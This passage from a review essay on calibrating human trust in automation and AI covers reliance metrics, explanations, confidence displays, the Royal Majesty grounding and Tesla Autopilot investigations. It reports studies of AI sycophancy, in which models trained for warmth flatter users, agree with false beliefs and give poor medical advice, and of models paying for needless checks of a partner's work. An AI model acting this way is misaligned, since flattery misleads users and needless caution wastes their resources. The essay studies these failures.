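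Cheng and colleagues' participants apparently had less reason, or less wish, to be suspicious when the AI took their side in a quarrel. The two experiments suggest that flattery works best when people don't recognise it, so relying on users to object is a poor safeguard. OpenAI faced this problem outside the laboratory in 2025, when it withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

### Training for warmth can reduce accuracy

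In the cases discussed so far, warmth has given users no information about accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) suggest in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* that warmth can also accompany lower accuracy. They trained five language models to give warmer and more empathetic answers and compared each with its original version.

On tasks where mistakes could be harmful, the warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, according to the paper's abstract. They gave incorrect facts and poor medical advice, and promoted conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. The models did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those scores could have missed the problem.

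This matters for calibration because the same change can push trust and accuracy in opposite directions. Suppose a user's trust in an assistant is 85 on a 100-point scale, and it is right 85% of the time. Training it to be warmer lowers its accuracy to 75%. If its new manner also raises her trust by 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, as in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, that is roughly 10 points out of 100, and her trust is now 95. She began with well-calibrated trust and now overtrusts the assistant by 20 points, although nobody has told her anything false about its accuracy. (The conversion is rough, since a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy.)

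The warmer models were least reliable when users said they were sad, which is especially troubling because users are likely to feel close to a chatbot in such conversations. Someone who tells a chatbot that they are sad may be looking for comfort, and people felt closer to Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot when they discussed personal matters.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested models, not the people using them, so their results don't show that any user was misled. They also don't show that warmth must reduce accuracy. Training on warm examples might make a model avoid contradicting people, and a developer could try to prevent this by including examples that correct mistakes kindly. But until someone has tested a particular assistant before and after such training, its users have no good reason to assume that becoming warmer didn't make it less accurate.

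### Short sessions and small stakes

Participants in these experiments had little at stake in the chatbots' answers. Kadambi and colleagues' participants, whose average age was 21, took part for course credit, for $15 or as volunteers, and a wrong date in American history would have had no consequences for them. In Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' test of emotional support, people imagined that they had dreamed of a giant talking sandwich chasing them through their old school. Talking to a chatbot about an imaginary nightmare involves little of the vulnerability that is part of Lee and See's definition of trust.

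Short sessions also leave little time for attachment. Two exchanges with each version of a chatbot are enough to form an impression of its manner, but the affective trust McAllister described was between colleagues who might feel a loss if one of them moved away. Comparing versions may also have exaggerated the effect of manner, because a cold chatbot probably seems colder just after a warm one, while someone who uses the same assistant every day may stop noticing its tone.

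Merritt's results suggest that the influence of liking can fade within a single task, as people gain experience. But the system in her study was a weapon detector, which participants had no reason to grow fonder of. Researchers have to follow daily users of an AI assistant for weeks or months to find out whether liking loses its influence on them too.

Most of the chatbot experiments also measure only what people say about their trust. A participant who rates a warm chatbot 0.6 points higher might still check its answers just as often. To measure the effect on reliance, researchers could give people real money to lose, let them check answers at a small cost, and count how many wrong answers they accept from a warm chatbot and from a plain one with the same error rate.

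## Experiments on calibrating reliance on AI advice

To judge how well people rely on AI advice, researchers need to know how people respond to both good and bad advice, and what they would have answered without it. If an experiment only counts how many wrong answers people accept from a chatbot, someone who rejects every answer gets the best score, even though the chatbot never helps her.

### Four ways for trust to miss the mark

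Lee and See describe how well trust matches a system's capability in four terms. Calibration is whether the overall level of trust fits the capability, resolution is how much trust changes with capability, functional specificity is how much trust differs between the system's functions, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next.

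The table gives an example of each property failing while the others roughly hold. In the table, the bookkeeper's trust score, out of 100, stands for her estimate of how often an assistant is right.

| What fails | How often the assistant is right | Her trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Three assistants: 50%, 60% and 70% | 70, 80 and 90 | She ranks them correctly but overtrusts each by 20 points |
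| Resolution | Three assistants: 50%, 70% and 90% | 68, 70 and 72 | She is right on average but barely distinguishes the best from the worst |
| Functional specificity | One assistant: 80% on domestic sales, 30% on imports, 70% overall | 70 for both | She overtrusts it on imports and distrusts it on domestic sales |
| Temporal specificity | One assistant: usually 75%, but 40% in the week after a tax change | 75 all year | She overtrusts it for a week after each change |

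The properties overlap, since someone with poor resolution also has the wrong level of trust in most individual systems. But failures in each need different remedies. A warning that AI assistants are less accurate than people think would help in the first case. In the third case, it might make her trust the import answers less, but it would also make her reject more of the good answers on domestic sales.

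With a chatbot, she may need to make even finer distinctions, because it can answer one import question correctly and get the next one wrong. Most recent experiments therefore study whether people can tell good advice from bad in each case.

### Answering twice

Suppose the bookkeeper and an AI assistant both correctly say that an invoice is taxable. An experimenter who sees only the bookkeeper's final answer can't tell whether she followed the assistant or already knew.

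Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this problem with a design from older research on how people take advice from one another. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. The researchers set aside the cases in which the person's first answer matched the AI's, because these don't reveal whom the person relied on. They use the remaining cases to calculate two measures:

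relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person kept their own right answer / all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong

Low relative AI reliance is a form of disuse, and low relative self-reliance is a form of misuse. Someone who always switches to the AI's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while someone who never switches scores the reverse.

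Suppose the bookkeeper has to decide whether each of 100 invoices is taxable. She would get 70 right alone, and her assistant gets 80 right.

| First answers | Invoices | Right if she never switches | Right if she always switches | Right if she switches selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the bookkeeper right | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
| Only the assistant right | 22 | 0 | 22 | 18 |
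| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 80 | 85 |

In the last column, she switches in 18 of the 22 cases where only the assistant is right, so her relative AI reliance is 82%. She keeps her own answer in 9 of the 12 cases where only she is right, so her relative self-reliance is 75%. She gets 85 invoices right, more than she or the assistant would get right alone.

To do this, she needs more than the right average level of trust. Suppose a colleague with the same first answers also knows that the assistant is right 80% of the time. If he switches to its answer in a random 80% of their disagreements, he will get about 78 invoices right. Switching every time would give him 80, but he cannot reach 85 using the average alone.

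He could even rely on the assistant as often as the bookkeeper does and still do much worse. She switches in 21 of 34 disagreements, 18 times correctly and 3 times wrongly. If he switches 21 times at random, he can expect to get only about 76 answers right, nine fewer than she does, even though they trust the assistant equally and rely on it equally often.

The 80% figure also overstates the assistant's accuracy in the cases that matter, which are those where it disagrees with her. It is right in only 22 of those 34 cases, or 65%. Most of its correct answers are on invoices she would have got right anyway.

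Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the bookkeeper always switched to the assistant's answer, she would get 80 right. She gets 85 because holding firm gains her 9 right answers when the assistant is wrong and loses her 4 when it is right. She can do this only if something distinguishes the assistant's errors from its right answers. If its errors are random, she can't detect them and should always use her own answer or always use the assistant's, depending on which of the two is more accurate. If the assistant often fails on imports, she can hold firm on those.

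*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people's performance with the best they could achieve by combining the information in their own predictions and the AI's. The bookkeeper, the AI or both are right on 92 of the invoices, but she could score 92 only by knowing who was right in every disagreement. She didn't have the information to do that, so it would be unfair to blame her for falling short. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, places relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in one of three main approaches and notes that research on their validity is still limited.

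### Explanations help people agree more than they help people discriminate

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people spot wrong AI advice by exposing bad reasoning. The AI either combined different types of data into one recommendation or gave separate recommendations. Adding explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and 3.8 points with separate advice. But the explanations did not change people's response to right advice measurably more than their response to wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

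A score for appropriate reliance can rise simply because people agree with the AI more often. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases and a user follows 80% of its answers at random. She follows 64 right answers and rejects 4 wrong ones, so she relies appropriately in 68 cases. If fluent explanations make her follow 85% of the answers, still at random, she follows 68 right answers and rejects 3 wrong ones. Her score rises to 71, although she is no better at spotting errors. If the assistant were usually wrong, the same explanations would lower her score.

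Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment can separate these effects. They analysed the judgments of 199 people who decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a text classifier that was right 86% of the time, but they chose 16 reviews so that it was right on only half of them. One group saw only the classifier's answer, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it highlighted. Participants earned 12 cents for each correct decision.

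With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, and relative self-reliance barely changed, going from 71.9% to 69.5%. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced underreliance without making people accept more bad advice. They also take the high relative self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The same figures look different when expressed as how often people switched:

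| What people saw | Switched when only the AI was right | Switched when only they were right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 points |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 points |

Without highlights, people switched almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Their high relative self-reliance therefore seems to come from a habit of keeping their first answer, and is little evidence that they could recognise bad advice. The highlights may have helped people tell good advice from bad, since the difference between the two switching rates grew by about seven points. However, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

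The effect on accuracy was small. After seeing the advice, people with highlights improved by 2.5 percentage points and those without got worse by 1.6. These changes differed significantly, but neither group did significantly better than people had on their own. Participants were initially only about 55% accurate, close to guessing, so they had little knowledge to help them recognise a bad explanation. A bookkeeper who knows the rules for catering invoices would have a better chance of recognising one.

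Other kinds of explanation have involved a trade-off between the two measures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only which features had mattered. But their relative self-reliance was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6%. The examples seem to have persuaded people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

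Bansal, Wu and colleagues had encountered this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). According to Schemmer and colleagues' summary, explanations that highlighted features made people's reliance less appropriate, while explanations that adapted to the AI's confidence made it more appropriate. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between decisions made with and without explanations. The early warning therefore still applies. An explanation often makes an answer more convincing, but there is little evidence that it reliably helps people catch a wrong one.

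*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving users supporting explanations only when their trust is low. It hypothesizes that this will reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance, and improve accuracy more than always giving explanations. This makes sense if a user distrusts a good answer. But if her trust is low because she has correctly noticed a mistake, a persuasive explanation could lead her to accept it.

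Unlike explanations, links to sources give users something to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews experiments on such cues, reports that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers. But citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the answer. The bookkeeper can open the official tax table to see whether the assistant's rate is right, but if she only notices the link, it reassures her without giving her any evidence.

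### What language models know and what users think they know

A language model often produces information about its own reliability that users don't see. When it chooses between four options, it assigns a probability to each, and researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Its written answer may sound equally sure whether that probability is 40% or 95%.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap with 301 American participants. In the first experiment, 122 of them read answers and explanations from one of three language models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from a standard set of academic and professional tests, while a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant judged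 40 answers without seeing the model's confidence.

The researchers measured two things. Expected calibration error is how far confidence departs from accuracy. To calculate it, they sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

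Suppose the bookkeeper is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 55% are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points.

The other measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Discrimination works like resolution at the level of single answers.

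| Model and questions | Discrimination by the model's confidence | Discrimination by participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own probabilities separated them fairly well. Participants were also less well calibrated than the models, mainly because they overestimated the answers' accuracy.

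The choice of questions may have exaggerated this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, including many that a model was unsure about. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so someone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have overestimated their accuracy. The choice of questions doesn't explain the poor discrimination, however, because people could have rated the wrong answers lower even if they expected most answers to be right.

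Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanation may sound more confident than the model's probabilities justify. First, developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, once a model has chosen an answer, it may produce the text most likely to follow that answer, which will usually support it.

### Putting the uncertainty into words

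In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, with 179 people, the models' answers opened with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations also varied in length. Some contained only the answer and the statement of certainty, typically nine words, while the longest typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

The wording strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest for answers that began with "I am not sure" and highest for those that began with "I am sure". People were also more confident in longer explanations, although length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the statement of certainty alone.

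In this experiment, the wording did not depend on the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the two, the researchers kept only the ratings in which they happened to match, such as "not sure" on a low-confidence answer. Among these ratings, people's calibration and discrimination were better than with the models' ordinary explanations.

This was a simulation from existing ratings, so nobody used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout. Such an assistant might work better than the simulation suggests if users learned that "not sure" reliably indicated low confidence, or worse if they grew tired of hearing it.

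More importantly, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve when the wording matched. They were better at recognising doubtful answers but didn't know the right ones. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful would help the bookkeeper much more, because she can look up the rate.

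Zhang, Liao and Bellamy reached a similar conclusion before chatbots became common, in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020). Showing people the AI's confidence helped them calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their decisions. They argue that improvement also depends on whether the person has knowledge the AI lacks. Steyvers and colleagues' data support both points.

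The models in that experiment are now old, and current ones answer many such questions better. But if a developer displays a newer model's confidence, the display still needs to discriminate between right and wrong answers as well as be calibrated. If an assistant is right 80% of the time and displays "80%" beside every answer, its display is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bookkeeper choose which answers to check.

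*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that this remains a serious limit. In one scenario, a model has well-calibrated confidence but is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, it would have to discard more than half of its right ones. Out of every 100 answers, the user would get fewer than 38 right ones and about 2 wrong ones. The paper also cites an average discrimination of 0.79, across 30 combinations of models and tasks, for a method that checks how much an answer's meaning varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. That is far better than Steyvers and colleagues' participants did, but many wrong answers would still appear reliable.

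A doubtful answer is still worth displaying if the user can check it. In the 5% scenario, the bookkeeper could check the answers the model would otherwise have withheld. Confidence displays therefore suit tasks where checking is possible but too slow to do every time.

### Making people answer first

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, changes what people do before they accept advice. For example, a system can make people give their own answer first or wait before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that the designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

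This is a problem for companies that judge a product by how much users like it. A bookkeeper who has to enter her own tax rate before seeing the assistant's will probably find the assistant less pleasant to use, and her affective trust may fall as her decisions improve. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* likewise describes cognitive forcing in its review as a technique that may reduce overreliance while requiring more effort.

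Reducing overreliance doesn't always improve decisions, though. People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up, even for a better one. Suppose that answering first makes the bookkeeper keep her answer in 11 of the 12 cases where only she is right, instead of 9, but switch in only 12 of the 22 where only the assistant is right, instead of 18. She will overrely on the assistant less, but her number of right answers will fall from 85 to 81.

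Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in their experiment. Participants had to answer alone before seeing the advice, because calculating the two measures required their first answers. The researchers suggest that this could have anchored participants to those answers and contributed to the low relative AI reliance of about 30% to 39%. The measuring method is therefore a form of cognitive forcing, and people who see an AI's answer straight away may rely on it more than these experiments indicate.

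### How well does stated trust predict reliance?

People's stated trust in automation only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. The dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) reviewed 14 articles that measured both stated trust and people's use of automation or agreement with it. The average correlation was .15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in reliance between people. A trust questionnaire would therefore probably be of little help to an employer trying to identify who is likely to misuse a system.

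The individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71. The .71 and another of −.16 both came from Muir and Moray's study of the pasteurisation plant, which had only six participants. The link between trust and monitoring was somewhat stronger. Across three eye-tracking studies, people who trusted the automation more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −.31.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, similarly conclude from their review that the correlation between trust and reliance (which they call "dependence") is quite low across people. In the experiments they reviewed that varied the automation's reliability, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their reliance when reliability went up. A company that improved its assistant and measured only trust would therefore overestimate how much its customers' behaviour had changed.

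These averages compare different people, so they don't show that a change in one person's trust has little effect on what that person does. Two bookkeepers may rate their trust in the same assistant at 60 and 80 out of 100 and use it equally often because they have the same workload and deadlines. If the second lost most of her trust after a penalty, she might stop using it. People also use rating scales differently, which weakens correlations between people but matters less when researchers follow one person over time.

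Self-confidence explains some of the gap. Like Lee and Moray, Patton found in experiments that people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. In one of the experiments, how demanding people found the task also affected their use of the automation.

Studies of AI advice have found links that are somewhat stronger but still modest. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, each additional point of trust on a seven-point scale apparently went with about 6 percentage points more relative AI reliance and 5 points less relative self-reliance. (The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but standardised effects that small would not be significant with 199 people, so they are probably differences per point of trust. This would make the correlation between trust and relative AI reliance roughly .23.)

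People with more trust were more likely to switch both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which matters more for calibration than the size of the correlation. Raising everyone's trust would help if the AI is usually right when people disagree with it and do harm if it is usually wrong, but it would not make people better at choosing when to switch in either case. The highlighted words changed how often people switched but had no detectable effect on trust, which averaged 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them.

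*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a higher correlation of .425 between people's trust in an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations, but also negative correlations, from −.17 to −.35, within three groups that saw different explanations or none. Both results can be true if the groups with more trust also followed the AI much more, but the differences between groups would have to be very large. One of the signs may also be a mistake, so the .425 is weak evidence. One participant's comment fits the positive correlation: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

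How well trust predicts reliance may also depend on the kind of trust measured. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a decision, talked to a chatbot and then decided again. Across the four conditions, 38% to 44% changed from approval to rejection. Of the dimensions of trust measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence significantly predicted reliance, with a coefficient of .209 after controlling for people's first decision. The *p*-value was .04, so the result needs replicating. It suggests that rational trust predicts people's behaviour better than affective trust when they take advice on a decision, even though a chatbot's warm manner can raise the trust they report.

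People can also rely more on a source they trust less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. The researchers attribute the students' trust to how they judged each source's knowledge, and their reliance to social factors that made AI easier to turn to. A student may think a professor is more likely to be right and still ask a chatbot because she doesn't mind looking ignorant in front of it. Persuading her to trust professors more would not remove that reason.

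### When a language model has to rely on others

Language models increasingly work with people and other AI systems, so they also have to choose whose work to use and when to check it. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested seven models on 324 simulated scenarios. In each, a model made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, check a partner's work, help the partner or take over. Because the researchers specified every probability and cost, they could calculate the best choice exactly.

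GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, made the best choice at all three stages in 314 scenarios (96.9%). The other six models did so in 56.5% to 81.5% of scenarios. The problems had stated rules, and each model attempted each scenario only once. In an office, nobody is given a list of a colleague's failure rates, so these results may be weak evidence of how well the same models would choose there.

One recurring error, close to disuse, was paying to check a partner's work when the check cost more than it was worth. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 29 of 32 such scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it in 26. In one scenario, a check cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. Many of the needless checks could not have changed the model's next decision, whatever the result.

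Chu and Huang also gave the models pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about a partner. Gemini and Sonnet changed their choices whenever the evidence called for it and kept them when it didn't, but some of their choices were too cautious. In a scenario about contracts, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner's success and move to one with performance incentives after a failure. Both models chose the incentive contract after a success and a more protective guaranteed contract after a failure. In Lee and See's terms, the models' reliance had good resolution but poor calibration, because it changed appropriately with the evidence but was too low in both cases.

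## Observation of deployed systems: autopilots, driver assistance and chatbots

In most experiments on trust, people who follow bad advice lose a few cents or nothing. People who use automation at sea, on the road or at work can lose far more, so their mistakes are better evidence of how people behave when something is at stake. But nobody measured their trust beforehand, so investigators have to infer it from logs, damage and what people say afterwards.

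### The *Royal Majesty*

The Royal Majesty, the cruise ship that Lee and See use as an example of misuse, left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite data, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The autopilot steered by these estimates, which did not account for wind or current, and the ship slowly drifted west.

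At 22:25 the next day the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. Lee and See put the time off course at 24 hours, whereas the NTSB says the crew failed to notice the problem for more than 34 hours, which is the length of the whole voyage. The ship ran aground about 33 and a half hours after it first lost satellite data.

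The receiver signalled the change only with a one-second chirp and a few small letters on a display in the chart room, behind the main console. Nobody had connected its external alarm. The autopilot had its own alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same heading and speed instruments, so they agreed and the alarm did not sound.

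The officers also plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the master required. However, they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the autopilot's map. Over 33 hours, about 33 plots would have seemed to confirm that all was well, although none was an independent check.

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and showed the ship's true position when it grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. The NTSB still concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them, because officers who did so regularly should have noticed the discrepancy.

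During the last evening, the officers on watch missed several other signs:

| Time | What happened | How the officer on watch responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 18:45 | A radar target appeared where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | He assumed it was that buoy without seeing it. It was probably a different one, about 15 miles away |
| From about 20:30 | Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights | The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing |
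| About 21:45 | The master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy | He said he had, although he hadn't |
| Shortly after 22:10 | A lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing |

The ship's depth alarm might have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still at zero, the setting used in harbour.

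### What the officers' trust rested on

The NTSB suggests that the officers may have thought a second source of position data unnecessary because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years (the ship had been in service for only three). That would be rational trust, built from experience. The explanation is plausible for the master and the chief officer, who had both joined the ship in 1992.

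This explanation fits the second officer less well. He had joined on 1 May 1995, had never worked with an integrated bridge system before, and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks, so he can't have learned from years of use that the GPS was reliable. He more likely picked up this belief, or just the habit of not checking, from the colleagues who trained him.

The officers had also learned from earlier voyages to rely on two signs of failure. When the GPS signal dropped out, the map on the radar screen had jumped about and the autopilot's alarm had usually sounded. A steady map and a silent alarm therefore seemed to mean that the position was right. This was reasonable for the failures they had seen, but the loose cable caused a failure with neither sign.

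The officers' overall trust in the GPS may have been about right, since it nearly always worked. Telling them that the alarm couldn't detect a loss of satellite data once both positions came from the same instruments would have helped more than telling them to trust the GPS less. The shipping company had bought no formal training in the system from its manufacturer, and the officers learned to use it on the job, mostly under normal conditions.

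The NTSB thinks the map display influenced the officers because it was vivid and seemed accurate. A vivid display can mislead people who have no feelings about it, and there is no evidence that anyone was fond of the autopilot or felt cared for by it.

The second officer told the master that he had seen the buoy, and his explanation for this is the strongest evidence that he trusted the system. He said that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar hadn't picked the buoy up. He may have believed this, or he may have been giving the best excuse he could for breaking the master's standing order to report any missing buoy. The NTSB lists overreliance on automation among the probable causes, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. "Overreliance" describes what the officers did, which the logs and charts support well, but what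 they believed is less certain.

Lee and See's contrasting example, the paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers, comes from Shoshana Zuboff's research. Disuse of this kind rarely leads to an inquiry, since running a mill a little less efficiently doesn't cause an accident. Accident reports are therefore a poor guide to whether people trust machines too much or too little on the whole, because they would contain far more misuse than disuse even if disuse were more common.

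### Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot controls a car's speed, keeps its distance from the vehicle in front and steers it within its lane. The driver has to supervise it constantly and take over when necessary. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, investigated whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

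According to NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* (2024), investigators analysed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023. They set aside 489, for reasons such as missing data, another vehicle being at fault, or Autopilot not being in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- In 211 crashes, the Tesla drove into a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
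- In 145, it left the road after losing grip, for example on a wet surface.
- In 111, it left the road after the driver had unintentionally switched off the automatic steering.

The first group included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died. For 109 of the crashes in that group, the investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

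| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable data, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

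NHTSA concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, meaning that drivers overtrusted it. This may well be true, but the crash data are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they leave out most drivers who noticed a hazard in time. Suppose 10,000 drivers using Autopilot approach a stopped lorry, and 9,900 brake while the other 100 crash. Investigators will find that every driver who crashed had failed to brake, although 99% of drivers were paying attention.

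To find out whether Autopilot made drivers less attentive, investigators would also need to know how many of the same drivers would have failed to brake without it. They couldn't calculate this from Tesla's records. NHTSA explains that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of the crashes reported to US police in 2021 set off airbags. The investigation therefore did not establish whether driving was more or less dangerous with Autopilot than without it.

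### Design as evidence of what drivers expected

The investigators based their conclusion partly on Autopilot's design. They compared it with similar systems from other carmakers and found it unusual because it took a high degree of control but monitored the driver weakly. Drivers in many of the crashes had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged. A driver who received no warning could easily have assumed she was paying enough attention, just as the officers on the *Royal Majesty* took the absence of an alarm to mean that their position was right.

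Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to adjust the steering, and switched its steering off if they persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed. Some Autopilot drivers may therefore have left the steering to the car because adjusting it was a nuisance, rather than because they trusted their system more than drivers of other cars trusted theirs.

The name "Autopilot" may have mattered too. NHTSA argues that it suggests a car that doesn't need its driver, while other carmakers use more cautious words such as "assist" and "team". Any overtrust the name caused would be based on what drivers had been told rather than what they had seen. But the investigators examined crashes and cars, and their published analysis doesn't include a test of how the name affected drivers' beliefs.

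In the 111 crashes that followed an unintentional override, the driver mistakenly thought the automatic steering was still on. The car's speed control stayed on when its steering switched off, so the car would have seemed to be driving itself as before. The investigators examined 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the override. Drivers needed a clearer signal of what the car was doing, since even one who knew exactly how well Autopilot steered could have crashed this way.

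Based on these findings, experience and the product's name are likely sources of drivers' trust, though neither is proven. The findings include almost nothing about affective trust. Some owners are probably fond of their cars, but researchers can't tell from a log of steering and braking whether that fondness made them less watchful.

### After the recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. It acknowledged that the system's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and issued a software update with more effective warnings. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

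The regulator soon doubted that the update had worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) notified Tesla of a query into the remedy's effectiveness. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving updated cars by then. Twenty crashes among about two million cars don't show that the update failed, since there might have been more without it. The regulator's tests are more direct evidence. With the camera obscured, its testers found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

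Regulators have since turned to Tesla's more ambitious system, Full Self-Driving, which also requires constant supervision. Tesla has renamed it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that in March 2026 regulators escalated an investigation of nine crashes in which the software had failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

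A crash in California in October 2026 shows how hard it is to infer trust from an accident. A Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked by cones and flares and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that the driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. Even if it was, he may have gone to sleep because he trusted the car to drive, or dozed off from exhaustion, as people do in ordinary cars.

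*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes federal filings on further deaths in which one of the two systems was reportedly on. Parts of the filings are redacted, so it is difficult for anyone outside Tesla and the regulator to judge what the drivers or the cars did wrong.

### Chatbot users and hallucinations

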